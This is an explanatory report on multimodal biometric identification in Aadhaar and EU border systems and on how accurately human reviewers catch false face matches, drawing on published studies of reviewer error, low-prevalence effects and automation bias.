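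A system that requires a match on every biometric would never identify someone who lacks one of them. India can't refuse such people, because the law entitles every resident to an Aadhaar identity number, including manual labourers with worn or cut fingers. *Role of Biometric Technology in Aadhaar Enrollment*, published by UIDAI, the agency that runs Aadhaar, put the share of people whom the system couldn't identify biometrically at 0.14% at the end of 2011. That would be about 1.7 million people in a population of 1.2 billion. When the system couldn't identify someone biometrically, staff relied on details such as names and addresses and checked for fraud by hand.

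### How one forged sample can defeat the system

If a door opens on either a fingerprint match or a face match, an impostor with a good fake fingerprint can get in. Requiring both matches forces the impostor to fake the face as well.

Score fusion can also fail here. A convincing fake fingerprint might give a likelihood ratio of 1,000,000, while the impostor's own face gives a ratio of one fifth. The product is 200,000, which passes the threshold of 100,000 from the earlier example. The ratios come from genuine samples, so they greatly overstate the strength of a high score as evidence when the finger may be fake. A developer can block this attack by also requiring a minimum score from each modality, but that brings back some of the missed matches that score fusion was supposed to avoid.

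Someone who wants a second Aadhaar number tries instead to avoid matching their own earlier record. Requiring both biometrics to match is then the weaker rule, because spoiling one sample is enough to avoid a match. Koner and colleagues describe people who present toe prints, the middle sections of their fingers, or a mixture of prints. The gallery generally has no such samples, so the search may find no duplicate.

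Aadhaar therefore uses separate software to detect forgeries. In UIDAI's own tests, it caught 99.5% of both fake fingerprints and fake faces, and wrongly flagged 0.5% of genuine samples. For irises, the figures were 99% and 1%. An attentive operator would notice someone scanning a toe instead of a finger, but UIDAI leaves enrolment to outside agencies and doesn't control it directly.

### Aadhaar's duplicate checks

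When someone applies for an Aadhaar number, the system searches the whole database to see whether that person already has one. In a trial with 40,000 people before the national rollout, using ten fingerprints and two irises together was more than ten times as accurate as using either fingerprints or irises alone. By the end of 2011, with 84 million people in the database, UIDAI reported a false positive identification rate of 0.057% and said the system missed 0.035% of duplicates. UIDAI (2012) credited the combination of fingerprints and irises for much of this accuracy.

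UIDAI measured these rates itself, and the second may be too low. Nadhamuni, then UIDAI's head of technology, said in a presentation that the duplicates seemed to have better images than the population as a whole. The Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research organisation, compared the FPIR with the rate that an earlier experiment implied for 84 million people, which was at most 0.0097%, about a sixth of what UIDAI found. If the FPIR grew in proportion to the gallery, it would reach about 0.8% at 1.2 billion people.

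This affects how much work reviewers have. At a million applications a day, UIDAI expected about 570 false matches to need manual review. If 0.8% of applications produced false matches, there would be about 8,000. Reviewers also handle the real duplicates, which made up about 0.5% of applications, or 5,000 a day, although a check of names and other details catches some of them first. UIDAI called the number of residents still wrongly refused after this review "negligible", which is reassuring but doesn't give an error rate.

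Koner and colleagues, several of whom work for UIDAI, have since tested a new system that also uses the face. It joins all the templates into a list of 3,456 numbers, but then computes a score for each modality and adds up the weighted scores, so in effect it fuses scores. The table shows how many duplicates it missed at an FPIR of 0.1%, with 20 million people in the gallery.

| Samples used | Duplicates missed |
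|---|---|
| One iris | 85.5% |
| Face | 63.6% |
| One fingerprint | 60.3% |
| Face and both irises | 13.7% |
| Ten fingerprints | 1.3% |
| Ten fingerprints and face | 0.51% |
| Ten fingerprints and both irises | 0.14% |
| All three modalities | 0.01% |

The face result is much worse than in one-to-one tests, where the same algorithm recognised 99.5% of people, because the search needs a much stricter threshold. The one-to-one tests allowed an FMR of 1 in 10,000. With 20 million people in the gallery, an FPIR of 0.1% requires an FMR of about 1 in 20 billion, and few pairs of photographs of the same person are similar enough to pass that threshold.

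The table also shows the advantage of fusing scores. The system missed only 0.51% when it added the face and fingerprint scores. If it had instead accepted either a face match or a match on ten fingerprints, it would have missed 0.636 × 0.013, or 0.83%, assuming the misses were independent, with about twice as many false positives.

The last figure in the table is less certain because Koner and colleagues also report miss rates of 0.05% (18 misses in 37,835 searches) and 0.28% for the same gallery size and FPIR. With a gallery of 220 million people, the system's miss rate at that FPIR was about 4%. The system has not yet run on the full 1.55 billion records.

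### European and American systems

The Entry/Exit System, which takes four fingerprints and a face image from each traveller, began operating in October 2025. eu-LISA (2026), the agency that runs the EU's large border databases, announced the system's full deployment in April 2026. A shared matching service compares the fingerprints and face images. Identity Week's *EU launches Shared Biometric Matching Service to boost security and migration management* gives the service's planned size as about 400 million templates. The asylum database Eurodac now uses the service too, according to Biometric Update's *EU rolls out new Eurodac system with facial biometrics, interoperability*.

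EU rules require the Entry/Exit System to miss fewer than 1.5% of registered travellers with fingerprints alone, and fewer than 1% with fingerprints and face together, at an FPIR of 0.1%. The real rates could be better or worse, and eu-LISA must measure them at least monthly. To find the FPIR, it searches for a traveller after excluding that person's own record, so any match must be false. The procedure is automatic and tests only the software, not the officers who act on its results.

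Independent tests of combined biometrics are scarce. According to eu-LISA's *Independent Evaluation of Biometric Technology in the EU*, European authorities rely mainly on NIST because the EU has no comparable testing body, but Koner and colleagues point out that NIST doesn't test searches that combine modalities. The same evidence is missing for US federal databases, although the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security hold faces, fingerprints and irises. NIST's older *Studies of Biometric Fusion* found that combining scores from several prints of the same finger cut false rejections by 45% to 73%. That is a large gain, but it is weak evidence of how often a federal search goes wrong today.

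### Face, gait and body shape at a distance

A distant camera can't capture fingerprints or irises, but it may capture how a person walks. IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence, runs a programme called BRIAR to recognise people from 300 metres or more, or from towers and drones. In *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range*, Liu, Chimitt and colleagues (2025) describe FarSight, a system for BRIAR that combines face, gait and body shape. They tested it on video of 424 people, with fewer than 900 people in each gallery. The table shows the share of people FarSight missed at an FPIR of 1%.

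| Modality | Face visible | Face hidden or unusable |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 57.1% | 82.5% |
| Gait | 75.9% | 78.3% |
| Body shape | 83.1% | 86.6% |
| All three | 44.9% | 69.3% |

Combining biometrics helps, but the system still misses nearly half of the people whose faces are visible, even when searching a gallery far smaller than a police database. Part of the gain comes from relying less on the face when the image is poor. On an earlier version of the test, this kind of weighting cut misses to 42.9%, from 49.1% with simpler score fusion.

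NIST ran its own test on BRIAR video in 2025, with one frontal photograph of each person in the gallery. FarSight missed 32% of people at the same FPIR, and three rival systems missed 53% to 66%. The test compared whole systems, so it doesn't show how much of FarSight's lead came from fusion.

Without a threshold, FarSight put the right person among the top 20 candidates in 95.5% of searches when the face was visible, against 80.0% with the face alone. A reviewer would then have to choose among the 20, and *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025) notes that identifying people in aerial footage is very hard even for humans.

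### What a reviewer can do when the biometrics disagree

When one biometric test accepts a person and another rejects them, the disagreement is a useful warning. Daugman's two rules force an answer anyway, as mheyman (2005) objected in the same mailing-list discussion as Geer. A system could instead refer these cases to a human reviewer.

In Daugman's example, both tests are wrong in only about 2 of the 200,000 attempts, and they disagree in about 2,200. A perfect reviewer would therefore reduce the total from 200 errors to 2. But a reviewer who always sided with the stronger test would still end up with 200, and would be right in 91% of the disagreements. The second biometric is worth having only if the reviewer can beat that figure. (Combining human and machine judgements by a formula is a separate option.)

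An untrained person has little chance of resolving a conflict between biometrics by looking at the samples. Most people can try to compare two faces, but comparing fingerprints is specialist work, and an ordinary officer can't interpret the fine texture in an iris image. UIDAI originally collected face photographs for human checks, even though its software searched only fingerprints and irises. If the fingerprints match and the faces don't, an ordinary reviewer will probably judge by the faces and may overrule the more reliable test.

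Finding out why the tests disagree is more useful. An officer at a border can clean the scanner, take the fingerprints again or check whether the system has mixed up two travellers' records. Similarly, when a police search of the Entry/Exit System returns a match involving poor fingerprints, EU rules require the system to warn the police that they need further checks to confirm it.

Combining biometrics doesn't help much with the burglar on the shop camera, because a system can compare only what the probe and the gallery have in common, and a CCTV still usually shows only a face. The police may have the burglar's fingerprints from an earlier arrest, but the still contains nothing to compare with them. A longer video might show the burglar's walk, but custody photographs don't record how anyone walks. The Entry/Exit System allows police to search by face alone in some cases. It can then return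 up to 200 files, and up to 200 more only if the user confirms that the first 200 didn't contain the person.

Taking a suspect's fingerprints later may not solve the problem either. If a live camera has matched a passer-by to a wanted person whose prints are on file, fingerprints can show whether police have stopped the right person. But if police found the suspect by comparing CCTV footage with custody photographs, fingerprints can only confirm that the suspect is the person in the custody photograph. They can't show that this person committed the burglary unless the burglar left prints in the shop.

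## How often do people catch a false face match?

A reviewer checking a CCTV still usually has only a face to compare, and it is nearly always a stranger's. When comparing pairs of good photographs, untrained people reject about 80% to 90% of the false matches that current commercial algorithms make, but they also reject about a third of the hardest true matches. When given a list of candidates, they are wrong about half the time. Software selected the faces in these experiments, but participants did not see its scores or verdicts, which can sway a reviewer.

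### Why strangers' faces are hard to compare

Most people can recognise a friend in a bad photograph because they have seen the face in different lighting, moods and hairstyles. With a stranger, they have only the two pictures and can't easily tell whether a difference comes from the person or the camera. According to *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024), average accuracy on pairs of unfamiliar faces is often only 70% to 80%, and lower when the pictures differ in viewpoint, quality or the person's age.

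Hair often distracts people when they compare faces. In *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026) asked students to sort photographs of one man from photographs of others. When he had braids in one picture and cropped hair in another, some students hesitated or rejected the right photograph, even though his face looked much the same.

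*Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* reports that some people consistently score at or near 100% when matching faces, while others barely beat chance. *Human oversight of Facial Recognition Technology in forensic applications*, which White, Towler and colleagues submitted as evidence to the UK Parliament in 2021, explains that most people do badly with unfamiliar faces yet think the task is easier than it is. An officer's confidence in a match is therefore weak evidence that it is right.

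### Sensitivity and response bias

A reviewer who accepts few false matches may be good at telling faces apart, or may just answer "different people" for almost every pair. Psychologists distinguish these possibilities with two measures from signal detection theory, a statistical account of decisions made on uncertain evidence.

Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", measures how well someone distinguishes true matches from false ones. Response bias, written c for "criterion", measures which answer they lean towards. If H is the share of true matches a reviewer accepts and F is the share of false matches they accept, then

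d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% gives 0, 84% gives about 1 and 16% gives about −1. A reviewer who accepts 84% of true matches and 16% of false ones has a d′ of 2 and a c of 0. A more cautious colleague who accepts 69% of true matches and 7% of false ones also has a d′ of about 2, but a c of about 0.5. A positive c means the reviewer leans towards answering "different people". Someone who accepts half of each kind has a d′ of 0, because their answers carry no information about which matches are true.

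A stern warning about wrongful arrests might make the first reviewer behave like the second. That reviewer would then accept fewer than half as many false matches, but would reject about twice as many true ones and be no better at comparing faces.

### Passport staff and lists of eight faces

The best-known test of people who review search results comes from the Australian passport office. When someone applies for a passport, software looks for the same face in existing passports under another name, and staff check the most similar faces it finds. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, recreated this check with real application photographs. They used Cognitec software to search more than a million passport images and showed participants the eight closest faces for each applicant, in random order. In half of the lists, they replaced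 the lowest-scoring face with an earlier photograph of the applicant. Participants had to pick out the applicant or say that the applicant wasn't there.

In the first experiment, 36 students each judged 300 lists. They were wrong on 55% of lists for adults in their forties, 59% for people aged 14 to 22 and 61% for children aged 6 to 13. The adults were easiest, presumably because children's faces change as they grow. This was despite an average gap of almost ten years between the adults' two photographs, compared with about six for the younger groups. One of the researchers later wrote, in Route Fifty's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* (2018), that the average person chose the wrong face 40% of the time.

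An error rate of 55% is worse than the 50% a student would have got by declaring every applicant absent, although that student would have caught no fraud. The students did learn something from the faces, because random guessing among the nine possible answers would be wrong 89% of the time. But they often picked a face when the applicant was absent.

The second experiment compared members of the public and students with two groups of passport staff. Everyone had 18 seconds for each list.

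| Group | People tested | Lists judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport officers | 24 | 48.1% |
| Facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

The passport officers checked about 60 candidate lists a day at work and had been in the job for eight years on average, yet they did no better than people who had never done the job. Length of service was not significantly related to accuracy among the officers or the examiners. Individual staff scored from 20% to 85%.

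The examiners were about 20 percentage points better, although there were only seven of them. Whether training or natural ability explains the gap is a separate question. They did better because they chose fewer wrong faces. When the applicant was in the list, they wrongly answered "not there" about as often as everyone else, but they were 20 points less likely to pick someone else. Avoiding wrong picks is the more useful skill in a police search, where the person picked becomes a possible suspect. The time limit may have understated the examiners' advantage, since White and colleagues cite other research in which examiners' expertise shows most when they have longer to look.

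These error rates are much higher than the 30% that Bruce and colleagues found in 1999, when participants looked for a young man's face among ten photographs and the pictures of him were taken only minutes apart. Ageing explains part of the difference, but only for lists that contain the applicant. Participants did just as badly when the applicant was absent, which White and colleagues attribute to the software having searched a million faces for the closest lookalikes.

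Half of the test lists contained the applicant, whereas by one estimate about 1 in 400 real passport applications is fraudulent. The test measures how well people compare the faces that software gives them, but not how often the passport office lets a fraud through.

### Better software finds closer lookalikes

The software in the passport study predates deep learning, the training of large neural networks that has since made face recognition far more accurate. A more accurate algorithm is better at finding both the right person and people who look like them. Clothier and colleagues (2024) compared candidate lists from older and newer algorithms. According to Argueta and colleagues' summary of the results, reviewers given the newer lists picked the right person less often when that person was present, and rejected the whole list less often when nobody matched.

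An agency can still benefit from replacing its old software. Suppose an old algorithm puts the right person on the list in 90% of searches and reviewers then pick that person half the time, so that 45% of searches succeed. A new algorithm that lists the right person in 99% of searches would do better overall unless reviewers picked that person from the list less than about 45% of the time. This benefit doesn't extend to searches for people who aren't in the gallery. In those searches, the new algorithm gives the reviewer a more convincing set of wrong faces unless the agency sets a threshold, which may leave the list empty and the reviewer with nobody to misidentify.

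When Heyer and colleagues gave Australian government face examiners lists of 10, 50 and 100 candidates, the examiners chose more wrong people and found fewer right ones on the longer lists. The examiners' faster decisions also tended to be more accurate, perhaps because people often recognise a true match quickly. If so, a match that an operator chooses after a long search deserves extra scrutiny.

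The size of the gallery has a similar effect, at least when people work from memory. Argueta and colleagues had 104 students learn a man's face, take a short break and then look for him in a line-up of six photographs. In some line-ups, the researchers replaced him with the closest lookalike an algorithm could find among 500, 5,000 or 24,000 police photographs. Students picked the lookalike 8% of the time with the smallest gallery, 9% with the middle one and 20% with the largest. A reviewer sees both pictures on the screen and doesn't rely on memory, so these percentages don't apply to a candidate list. But a gallery of 24,000 is tiny by police standards, and lookalikes from a national database should be even closer.

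### When the software's mistakes are easy to spot

*A Comparison of Human and Machine Learning Errors in Face Recognition* (Estévez-Almenzar, Baeza-Yates and Castillo, 2025) reports a much more encouraging result. The researchers ran two academic algorithms on 5,460 pairs of photographs and collected the 126 pairs of different people that at least one algorithm had wrongly matched. Three people judged each pair online, and the researchers averaged their answers. The groups of three accepted only six of the false matches (4.8%).

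They were much worse at the opposite error, rejecting about 30% of the pairs that showed the same person. An algorithm had already missed most of those pairs, so ordinary true matches would probably be easier. Averaging three answers removes some individual mistakes, so the 4.8% understates a single reviewer's error rate.

The result was probably good mainly because the false matches were unconvincing. The researchers treated missed matches and false matches as equally serious and set a loose threshold accordingly. Each algorithm wrongly matched at least 1.3% of the pairs of different people, a false match rate (FMR) more than ten times as high as 1 in 1,000. Some false matches paired people whom the participants saw as differing in gender expression or ethnic appearance, and the participants rejected these with particular confidence. A police system with a strict threshold would rarely show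 a reviewer such a pair.

The race of the reviewer also seemed to matter. White participants misjudged 10% of pairs of white faces and 45% of pairs of Black faces. Black participants misjudged 4% of Black pairs and 55% of white pairs. Asian participants did not do better with Asian faces. These rates combine both kinds of error and come mostly from pairs that the algorithms got wrong, so they don't show how often a white officer would accept a false match of a Black suspect. They do suggest that review could widen a racial disparity in the software's errors, depending on who reviews the matches.

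The passport study found the opposite of what this pattern would predict, with accuracy of 52.3% for non-white applicants and 48.1% for white ones. White and colleagues suggest that because about three-quarters of Australian passport holders are white, the software had many more white faces to search for a close lookalike. If they are right, the racial make-up of the gallery can affect accuracy more than reviewers' difficulty with other races does.

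### 801 reviewers and four commercial algorithms

None of these experiments tested whether a stricter threshold changes how well people catch the false matches that remain. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* predicted that false matches at strict thresholds would be rare but much harder for people to detect. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, has since tested this directly. It ran each of four commercial algorithms of similar accuracy on high-quality, passport-style photographs of about 2,000 people.

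For each algorithm, the researchers found the thresholds that gave an FMR of 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million, which divided the scores between them into three bands. A false match in the lowest band would pass the 1 in 1,000 threshold but fail the 1 in 10,000 threshold. After removing twins, the researchers took the three highest-scoring pairs of different people from each band. From the scores above the top band, they added the three lowest-scoring pairs that showed the same person on different days.

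Each of 801 untrained volunteers judged the 12 pairs from one algorithm on a seven-point scale, from "absolutely certain" the people were different to "absolutely certain" they were the same. The volunteers had no time limit and did not see the algorithm's scores or decisions. The researchers counted "I am not sure" as a rejection.

| Band, by FMR | False matches accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|
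| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 8.5% | 1.81 | 0.46 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10.4% | 1.70 | 0.41 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million | 21% | 1.24 | 0.18 |

(The 10.4% follows from the published d′ and c for that band.) Reviewers accepted more than twice as many false matches in the highest band as in the lowest, and most of the increase came between the two highest bands. They accepted only 67% of the true matches, even though all four algorithms had scored those pairs higher than any of the false ones.

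The simplest explanation for the fall in c is that the faces looked more alike, not that people became more willing to say "same person" when the pairs were harder. The volunteers saw all the pairs mixed together in random order, so they couldn't have known which band they were looking at. Every band also shares the same 67% for true matches, so both d′ and c must fall whenever more false matches get through.

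The four algorithms differed in how easily people caught their errors. In the highest band, the published figures imply that reviewers accepted about 16% or 17% of the false matches from two of the algorithms, 24% from the third and 29% from the fourth. Edakoth and colleagues conclude that buyers should consider how well people can catch an algorithm's mistakes as well as how many it makes. That is sensible, but the evidence for ranking these four is weak because there were only three pairs per band. About 200 people judged each algorithm's pairs, so the percentages are precise for those pairs, but a single pair of lookalikes could account for much of the difference.

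### What a strict threshold and a reviewer achieve together

Edakoth and colleagues warn that strict thresholds have the unintended consequence that reviewers catch a smaller share of the remaining errors. An algorithm that makes 10 million comparisons between different people produces 10,000 false matches at an FMR of 1 in 1,000, and 100 at an FMR of 1 in 100,000. The table applies the reviewers' acceptance rates to the false matches in each band. Nobody tested pairs above the highest band, so reviewers are assumed to accept 21% of those too.

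| Where the false match scores | Accepted, threshold at 1 in 1,000 | Accepted, threshold at 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest band | 765 of 9,000 | – |
| Middle band | 94 of 900 | – |
| Highest band | 19 of 90 | 19 of 90 |
| Above the highest band | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Total | 880 of 10,000 | 21 of 100 |

The stricter threshold cuts the algorithm's false matches 100-fold, but the errors that survive review fall only about 42-fold, from 8.8 in 100,000 comparisons to 2.1 in a million. This is because reviewers remove 79% of the false matches at the stricter threshold, down from 91%. The stricter threshold still leaves far fewer innocent people wrongly matched, so loosening it to make reviewers' work easier would be a mistake.

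The threshold also rejected a smaller share of true matches than the reviewers did in this experiment. At every setting, the algorithms missed at most 1% of true matches on these photographs, whereas the reviewers rejected 33% of the ones they saw. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the reviewers, who saw only the lowest-scoring true matches, but the gap is large. A strict threshold rejects many more true matches on blurred CCTV stills, so the result could be different there.

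The 42-fold figure depends on several assumptions, of which the choice of pairs probably matters most. Each algorithm had roughly 2,000 false matches in its lowest band and about 20 in its highest, and the study used the top three from each. The three from the lowest band are much less typical of their band, so most of the other false matches there are probably easier to reject. If reviewers accepted only 4% of the false matches in that band, they would miss 475 errors at the looser threshold, and the improvement would be about 23-fold.

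The missing data above the top score band matter less to this calculation, because the stricter threshold would still reduce surviving errors about 31-fold even if reviewers accepted every false match that scored there. But they matter a great deal for police use. The live system in London and South Wales has an implied FMR of about 1 in 60 million, and a national search would need about 1 in 1.9 billion to keep false positives to 1%. At those settings, every false match would score higher than any the volunteers saw. Edakoth and colleagues expect people to do worse on such pairs, but nobody has measured how much worse.

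The volunteers were also untrained, and examiners would probably catch more false matches. But the volunteers had sharp photographs taken in good light, compared one pair at a time and didn't know the algorithm's result. Most police reviewers lack at least one of these advantages.

### When false matches are rare

Three-quarters of the pairs in that experiment showed different people, so volunteers who leaned towards "different" would usually be right. Border officers, however, see few mismatches, because nearly every traveller carries their own passport. People tend to miss things more often when those things are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and first studied it in tasks such as screening baggage for weapons. Papesh, a psychologist who has tested it with faces, describes it in Scientific American's *How Hard Is It to Catch a Fake Passport?* as a growing unwillingness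 to report a target that seldom appears.

Participants in an experiment by Papesh and Goldinger (2014) missed 25% of mismatches when half of the face pairs showed different people, and nearly 50% when only 10% did, as Mueller and colleagues report. Experience doesn't seem to help. In *When experience does not promote expertise*, Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021) ran three experiments that included security professionals. In all three, participants missed more mismatches when mismatches were rare, whatever their job or length of service.

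Other researchers have looked for the effect and not found it. Bindemann, Avetisyan and Blackwell (2010), in *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, varied how often mismatches occurred and saw no significant change in accuracy. *Low prevalence match and mismatch detection in simultaneous face matching* reports that Stephens and colleagues (2017) did not find the effect either.

The latest negative result is weak evidence. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, gave 78 people three blocks of 40 pairs, in which 50%, 10% and 5% of the pairs were mismatches. Unlike the volunteers in the American study, these participants also saw an algorithm's answer. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the blocks. But the 10% block had only four mismatches and the 5% block only two, so the result depends heavily on how hard those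 few pairs were. Performance on mismatches did drop in the 10% block, and the drop narrowly missed statistical significance.

Feedback may explain some of the disagreement. Kokje and colleagues point out that Papesh and Goldinger told participants whether each answer was right, whereas researchers who found no effect on accuracy generally didn't. A participant who is repeatedly told that "same person" was correct will learn to expect it. *You shall not pass*, a later set of experiments, confirmed that feedback made the effect stronger. At a real border, feedback is one-sided because an officer who admits an impostor may never find out.

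Kokje and colleagues found that people leaned towards "match" when mismatches were rare. Several earlier experiments found the same shift, including one that found no loss of accuracy. The shift is therefore well established, and the dispute is mainly about how many extra false matches it causes. Overall accuracy can hide these errors, since a reviewer who accepts every pair still scores 90% when 90% of pairs are true matches.

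In *You shall not pass*, participants made more errors on whichever kind of pair was rarer, mismatches or matches. An operator who searches without a threshold sees almost nothing but wrong faces, and so should be more likely to overlook the right one. With an accurate live system, the danger is that the operator will accept a wrong face, because false alerts are rare. London's cameras raised about 200 true alerts for each false one in 2024–25.

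Response bias (c) gives a rough idea of the possible effect. In the highest band of the American study, reviewers with a d′ of 1.24 and a c of 0.18 accepted 21% of false matches. If these reviewers came to expect true matches and their c fell to, at a guess, −0.3, they would accept 37%, even with no change in d′, their ability to tell faces apart. The lowest rate of mismatches in any of these experiments was 5%, about ten times the share of false alerts in London.

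## Does seeing the system's answer change the reviewer's judgement?

In most experiments on false matches, reviewers judged the faces without knowing the software's answer. Police reviewers usually know it, from a ranked list with scores or a live alert. People tend to shift their judgement towards an answer they have seen, whether it is right or wrong. Because good software is usually right, this makes them more accurate overall but worse at catching the software's mistakes.

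### When is it reasonable to follow the machine?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer in place of one's own judgement. Agreeing with a machine isn't always bias, though. A reviewer who judges 75% of pairs correctly, working with software that is right about 98% of them, would make fewer mistakes by copying all its answers. But the review would then be pointless, because it would never correct the software's errors.

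Researchers can measure how the software's answer affects a reviewer by comparing the reviewer's accuracy when the software is right with their accuracy when it is wrong. In an invented example, a reviewer working alone judges 75% of pairs correctly, and the software is right on 95% of pairs. With the software's answer on the screen, the reviewer is correct on 90% of the pairs the software got right and 50% of those it got wrong. The reviewer's overall accuracy rises to 88%, but they now correct only half of the software's errors instead of three-quarters. An agency that measured only overall accuracy would miss this decline and think the safeguard had improved.

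A drop in accuracy when the software is wrong doesn't prove that the reviewer relied on it unreasonably. Someone who can't decide about a pair has good reason to defer to more accurate software, even though it will sometimes be wrong. Easy pairs are a stronger test because a sensible reviewer would still correct obvious errors. A reviewer who accepts those too has let the software's answer replace their own judgement.

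### Right labels and wrong labels

At an electronic passport gate, software compares the traveller with the passport photograph, and an officer supervises its decisions. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, imitated this task with 210 pairs of photographs, of which 15 showed different people. Each pair was labelled "same", "different" or "unresolved". In the first two experiments, 60% of the labels were right, 20% were wrong and 20% were "unresolved". They rotated the labels across participants so that each pair appeared with all three, which kept the wrong labels from being concentrated on the hardest pairs.

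Thirty students took part in each experiment. The researchers told the first group to ignore the labels, and the second to check each pair carefully because some labels were wrong. The table shows the share of pairs the students judged correctly.

| Instruction | Pair shows | Right label | No answer | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the labels | Same person | 81% | 76% | 72% |
| Ignore the labels | Different people | 69% | 63% | 61% |
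| Check the labels | Same person | 85% | 74% | 66% |
| Check the labels | Different people | 70% | 69% | 48% |

The last row matters most for false matches. A wrong "same" label lowered the accuracy of the students who were checking by 21 percentage points, and they accepted just over half of these false matches. A correct "different" label hardly helped them.

Telling people to ignore the labels roughly halved the gap between correctly and wrongly labelled pairs, but didn't remove it. With so few students, the difference between the two groups on wrongly labelled pairs was not statistically significant. London similarly tells operators not to assume that a high rank means a match, which may help a little.

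In the third experiment, the students first saw 140 correctly labelled pairs, and for the first 70 they learned after each answer whether they were correct. Wrong labels appeared in the last 70 pairs. Accuracy there was lower with wrong labels than with right ones, by 25 points for matches and 39 points for mismatches. An operator whose system has been right for weeks is in a similar position. The 39-point figure is a rough estimate because each student saw only one mismatch labelled "same" in that block.

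### People accept weaker evidence

Labels could do this damage by distracting people from the faces, or by changing how much resemblance they need before they accept a match. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) tried to tell these explanations apart in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*. They gave 376 volunteers 12 difficult pairs of faces on paper. One group saw only the faces. The others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", which they believed came from either a computer or another person. Half of the labels were wrong.

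Volunteers accepted 25% of the false matches when the label read "same", 17% when it read "different" and 19% when there was no label. They accepted 72%, 66% and 70% of the true matches, respectively. Their sensitivity (d′) didn't change significantly, so they were still looking at the faces and could tell them apart about as well as before. Their response bias (c) fell from 0.27 with a "different" label to 0.05 with a "same" label, so they accepted a match on weaker evidence when the label read "same". On doubtful pairs, the shift was about one step on the seven-point answer scale, enough to turn an unsure answer into a tentative match.

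The labels swayed volunteers equally whether they were said to come from a person or a computer, even though more volunteers distrusted other people's identifications (18%) than a computer's (8%). An investigator in London who receives an operator's match report may therefore be as easily influenced as the operator was, even without seeing the software's score.

Lowering the standard of evidence can be the right response to a good machine. In signal detection theory, the criterion that produces the fewest errors is

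c* = ln[P(different) / P(same)] / d′

where the two probabilities are the chances, before the reviewer looks at the faces, that they show different people or the same person. Suppose the software has answered "same" and such answers are right 95% of the time. For a reviewer with a d′ of 1.39, the value for volunteers who saw no labels, c* is about −2.1. This reviewer would make very few errors overall, but would accept about 92% of the software's false matches.

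The volunteers' shift of 0.22 is much smaller. The formula weights both kinds of error equally, and by that measure people follow accurate software too little. If accepting a false match is 19 times as harmful as rejecting a true one, the best criterion goes back to zero, and the reviewer accepts about 24% of false matches. How far reviewers should follow the software therefore depends on how much harm each error does. An agency that wants a check on wrongful arrests should want its reviewers to follow the software much less than an agency that only wants the most correct answers.

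### Hidden faces, rare mismatches and little time

People rely on the software more when they can see less of the face. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* reports an experiment in which 150 volunteers judged the same kind of labelled pairs, some with a digital mask over one of the faces. The difference in c between the two labels rose from 0.21 without masks to 0.45 with them. Volunteers who saw masked faces accepted 33% of false matches with a "same" label and 13% of those with a "different" label.

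Volunteers who saw partly hidden faces were much less accurate than those who saw whole faces, but no less confident. A blurred CCTV still also hides parts of a face, so it may have a similar effect, and an operator who relies heavily on the software may not realise it.

Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) found in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* that people relied more on the algorithm when they had to hurry. Live operators have to decide before the person walks away, and Fysh and Bindemann note that one officer may have to supervise up to seven passport gates at once. Relying on the software saves time and usually gives the right answer, but it leads the operator to the wrong one when an alert is false.

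Border officers also expect a match because impostors are rare. Mueller and colleagues studied both influences together by showing people an algorithm's output for pairs of which only 10% were mismatches. The algorithm helped people with the mismatches, but it could also bias them. They leaned towards "match", especially when they saw only the algorithm's verdict. The participants knew how rare mismatches were, and the experiment had no comparison with an equal mix of matches and mismatches. It is therefore unclear how much of this leaning came from that rarity and how much from the algorithm.

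### Better than people alone, worse than the machine alone

Defenders of human review can reply that people who see the software's answer usually do better than people who don't. The best evidence is Carragher and Hancock's *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (2023). In five online experiments, participants judged 84 face pairs alone and then another 84 with the computer's answer shown on screen. The real algorithm used in the test made no mistakes on these pairs, so the researchers reversed some of its answers. In most of the experiments, they reversed answers for the pairs closest to its threshold.

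| Simulated machine | Machine alone | People alone | People with its answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 97.6% | 75.5% | 83.5% |
| Verdict and similarity score | 97.6% | 76.2% | 86.6% |
| Accuracy disclosed | 92.9% | 76.6% | 84.0% |
| Accuracy not disclosed | 92.9% | 74.3% | 81.2% |
| Errors on easy pairs | 90.5% | 75.3% | 82.9% |
| Errors on hard pairs | 90.5% | 76.5% | 83.1% |

People's accuracy improved in every row but never reached that of the machine alone, because they overruled many of its correct answers and missed some of its errors. They didn't simply follow the machine's answers. Two other groups worked with a machine that was right only 54.8% of the time, and their accuracy didn't change significantly, even in the group that didn't know how poor the machine was.

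The easy pairs are the stronger test of automation bias because people working alone had judged each of them correctly at least 89% of the time. If participants had corrected the machine's errors on these pairs and followed it on everything else, they would have scored close to 100%. Instead, their accuracy on the easy pairs fell when the machine was wrong. It fell further on the hard pairs, so some of their reliance was sensible, but they also deferred to the machine on pairs that most people judge correctly alone.

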